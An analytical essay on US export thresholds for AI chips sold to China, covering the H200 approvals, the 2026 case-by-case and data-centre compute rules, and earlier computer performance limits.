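On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could apply to sell the H200 to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* reports that he had already refused to allow the B30A, a China version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell design. The council calculates that the H200 has over six times the H20's processing power and nine times the permitted maximum. That maximum is evidently close to the lower TPP limit of 1,600. The H200 has 3.3 times the higher limit of 4,800.

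The January 2026 rule, which opened case-by-case review to such chips, again seems to base its limits on existing products. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* lists AMD's MI325X, which BIS named as an example, with a TPP of 20,800 and memory bandwidth of about 6,000 GB/s, just under the limits of 21,000 and 6,500 GB/s.

This time, however, the conditions made it hard to design a chip for the limit. BIS required that:

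- the chip was already on sale in the United States when the rule came out;
- the seller explained any change in its specifications since launch;
- an independent American laboratory tested samples from each shipment;
- total shipments to China stayed at or below 50% of the number shipped to US customers.

The laboratory checks interconnect bandwidth and memory capacity as well as the two quantities the rule limits, so BIS no longer has to rely on the manufacturer's published specifications. The volume condition caps a chip's shipments to China at half of its US shipments, which limits how far buyers can make up for weaker chips by buying more of them. If Nvidia sold no H20s in the United States, the H20's cap was zero, so the weaker chip built for China could not use a route that was open to the H200.

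Case-by-case review shifted the uncertainty from chip specifications to officials' decisions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to speed up approvals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concluded that the H200 policy and the parallel push to restrict cloud access sent mixed signals about what Washington wanted.

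Approval also did not guarantee delivery. In January 2026, the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2026) cited reports that Chinese orders for H200s exceeded two million, against an inventory of about 700,000. Yet in July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Beijing also had its own controls. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries in August, but most of each company's US-approved allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

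Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from this generation to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia announced the halt on 17 November 2026, a day after BIS released its rule on remote access. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) adds that the company left Chinese data-centre revenue out of its next forecast.

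### Were the limits revised fast enough?

BIS took a year to replace the 2022 test, and about 18 months passed between the 2023 test and the memory limits. A Chinese designer needs two to three years to develop a new chip, so BIS changed the rules faster than anyone could design a processor from scratch, but much more slowly than a company with a finished chip could adapt. Nvidia had the A800 in production in the quarter before the 2022 rule, and Biren changed its published bandwidth within about a month of the rule.

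Buyers can also stockpile chips before a revision takes effect. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* reports that Huawei and other Chinese companies stockpiled seven million Samsung HBM chips, probably worth over $1 billion, in the month before the December 2024 restrictions began. A faster revision leaves less time to stockpile but gives sellers less warning.

### The older limits on computers

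The United States controlled computer exports by speed long before it controlled exports of AI chips. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) describes a system in which the Commerce Department grouped countries into tiers and reviewed exports of computers above a performance threshold to certain destinations and users.

In the 1990s, the US set export limits on computers by their composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). For civilian buyers in the tier that included China and Russia, the limit rose 27-fold, from 7,000 MTOPS in 1996 to 190,000 in 2002. Officials had little choice but to raise it, because ordinary business computers kept reaching the old limits. Requiring licences for such widely available machines would have cost American sellers a great deal without denying foreign armies much.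 Buyers could also connect ordinary machines into a cluster for more computing power.

In 2006 the department switched to Adjusted Peak Performance. *Back to Bits* (2025) cites the department's guide to this measure, which counts only arithmetic at 64 bits or more. It multiplies each processor's speed by 0.9 if the processor works on long lists of numbers at once and by 0.3 if it doesn't, then adds up the results in weighted teraflops. The first limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops, and officials repeatedly raised this limit too.

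Measuring 64-bit arithmetic suited weapons simulation and weather forecasting but would have been useless for AI. The H800 card manages 0.8 teraflops at 64 bits, so it would score at most 0.72, below even the 2006 limit. The BR100 can't do 64-bit arithmetic and would score zero. A measure can therefore stop tracking the capability of concern even if nobody tries to get around it, because the important work changes.

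AI thresholds have not risen in the same way. BIS set the main processing limit at 4,800 in 2022 and kept it there in 2023, while tightening the conditions around it. BIS could hold the number down partly because the data-centre criterion exempts most consumer chips from the stricter tiers. But as AI chips improve, the gap between the limit and the best products widens, which pleases supporters of the controls and makes the policy more expensive for sellers. The ceiling of 21,000 for case-by-case review resembles the earlier increases, although a chip below it still needs a licence.

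The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) proposed making such adjustments routine. Under its "rolling technical threshold", BIS would set the limit each year from an intelligence assessment of the chips that China could make in quantity. The committee noted a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025. A rolling threshold would tie the limit to what Chinese buyers could get anyway, which was also the practical argument for raising the old computer limits. But it would give Chinese designers an odd influence over US policy, because each improvement in a domestic chip could allow US companies to sell a better competing chip in China.

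### What redesign says about the policy

Gupta and colleagues regard thresholds as "deeply flawed" because software keeps getting more out of permitted hardware. On this view, a rule can fail even if every company obeys it. The H20 complied fully, and Tencent still trained a strong model. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) likewise argues that Chinese laboratories have adapted to hardware limits, citing DeepSeek's cheaper models. It accepts, however, that the controls restrict the laboratories' computing resources.

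SemiAnalysis' *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* also declared that US sanctions had failed, but for a different reason. The Chinese foundry SMIC had made a Huawei processor on a 7-nanometre process. This is evidence about the controls on manufacturing equipment, but it is little help in judging whether 4,800 was the right limit for a chip.

Others think the whole purpose of a threshold is to make companies sell weaker chips. They expect companies to design products just below the limit, and they judge success by how far that limit is below the best chips. The Council on Foreign Relations defends the controls on roughly these grounds. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that technical thresholds are imperfect but workable, and that the October 2023 revision covered the relevant chips so well that smuggling replaced legal workarounds. However,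 the H20 was a legal workaround that was widely used after that revision.

The case for thresholds is stronger for some chips than for others. Nvidia cut the H100's arithmetic performance by 85% to make the H20, so the rule imposed a large loss on anyone who wanted to train models with it. Biren removed only one interconnect link from the BR100. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* lists several aims behind the 2022 controls, including cutting off China's access to high-end chips and preventing it from designing and making its own. Letting TSMC make a seven-link BR100 would have served neither of these aims.

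One commercial argument for numerical limits is that sellers need to know in advance what is legal, and BIS used it to defend its foundry rule in 2025. A company can invest in a permitted product only if it expects the product to stay permitted. The H20 shows the risk, because it met every published limit and Nvidia still took a $5.5 billion charge. In 2023, Goujon and Kleinhans read the revised rules as a warning to chipmakers not to bother developing high-performance products for China, and advised that anyone selling just below the limits would have to allow for another change. A government that wants to discourage redesign has a reason to move the limit whenever a company meets it, but doing so removes the certainty that made the limit useful to lawful trade.

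The remaining objection is that controls create a protected market for Chinese chips. *Chips, China, and Choke Points* (2025) calls US policy counterproductive and warns of serious damage to the American chip industry. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued the case on commercial grounds in April 2026, calling the concession of the Chinese market a "disservice to our country". By August, James described domestic chips as having cornered that market.

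Rising sales do not prove that Chinese chips have caught up. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia, and that restrictions on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive for China. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, the analyst Martijn Rasser rejects, at least for the most advanced processors, a claim that China could master the whole supply chain by 2028.

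If Chinese companies bought few H200s because Beijing's import licences limited deliveries, US thresholds cannot explain all of the demand for domestic chips.

Better data could help decide between these accounts. One useful comparison would be the number of chips, the time and the electricity needed to train the same model on H20s and on H100s. If the H20 run needs only slightly more, Gupta and colleagues are right about training. If it needs several times as much, the threshold achieves much of what its defenders want, even though the run eventually succeeds. The argument about substitution could be tested by looking at what Chinese companies buy when a better American chip is legally available and neither government limits the quantity. The H200 could have provided that test, but both governments restricted its sale. The argument about lawful trade could be tested by comparing how much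 sellers invest in permitted products, and how much they later write off, under published limits and under individual letters.

### What the alternatives cost

BIS has tried most of the obvious alternatives to a single number, often several at once.

| Approach | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Several limits, any of which triggers a licence | Keeping one strength, such as memory, by sacrificing another | Covers more ordinary chips |
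| Tiers with advance notice | Unreviewed sales just below the top limit | A 25-day wait and an uncertain answer |
| Letters to individual companies | Further sales while officials draft a public rule | Competitors and customers may not know the terms |
| Lists of companies | Redesign by a known company | New or hidden companies escape until officials identify them |
| Foundry presumptions | False performance figures from a foundry's customers | Honest designers lose access too |
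| Limits on a data centre's total compute | Pooling many chips for a restricted customer | Operators must trace customers and track use over time |

How limits combine matters more than how many there are. The 2022 test let a designer avoid the controls by staying below whichever limit required the smaller sacrifice. Under the April 2025 limits, a chip needed a licence if it reached any one of them. The House committee's proposal would use TPP, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth together. Ning and Wentzlaff's results support combining measures, which narrowed the spread in performance among similarly rated chips by a factor of up to 42.4.

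Even good hardware metrics don't account for software or the system around the chip. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) reports that three software changes raised one AMD chip's output from 192 tokens per second to 3,660 running the same model. An Nvidia B200 produced 941 tokens per second in an eight-GPU server and 4,130 in a rack of 72 linked GPUs. A regulator who looked only at the chip would see no difference in either case.

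That supports measuring the whole installation, as the November 2026 rule begins to do. According to Morrison Foerster, a seller needs a licence if it knows that covered chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 of combined TPP to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that limit. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would total about 2.7 times the limit if they matched the H100's arithmetic speed.

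Before this rule, a Chinese company could rent the computing power of chips it could not import. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* traces this to a 2009 opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A chip threshold could not prevent such rentals, since the chips never went to China.

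A combined limit directly addresses the use of many weaker chips in place of fewer powerful ones, because 12 chips with a TPP of 5,000 count the same as three with a TPP of 20,000. It also continues to apply after delivery. According to BIS, an operator that later starts providing large amounts of compute to covered companies needs a licence, and operators that already did so have 90 days to get one. Officials will review applications case by case, and the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

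Data-centre operators must find out who ultimately owns each customer and how much computing power that customer uses. A chip's TPP is more or less fixed when it ships, but a customer's share of a data centre can change every hour. Meters built into the chips might eventually help. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) estimates that one proposed design would take up less than 1% of an H100's die, but classes the technology as needing more research. China's Commerce Ministry has also threatened countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

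The new control still depends on the chip thresholds. It applies to items in ECCN 3A090 and related entries, so a data centre full of chips below the 2023 limits, such as the H20, would apparently stay outside it, however large the total.

Operators can also design to the new limit. Three data centres that each provide 700 H100s to Chinese customers have a TPP of only about 11 million each, but 33 million combined. BIS adds them together if they are "linked", meaning the operator has networked them to share work and data as a unified whole. Morrison Foerster already advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS might count those sites as one, and to consider separating the computing power that serves Chinese customers from the rest.
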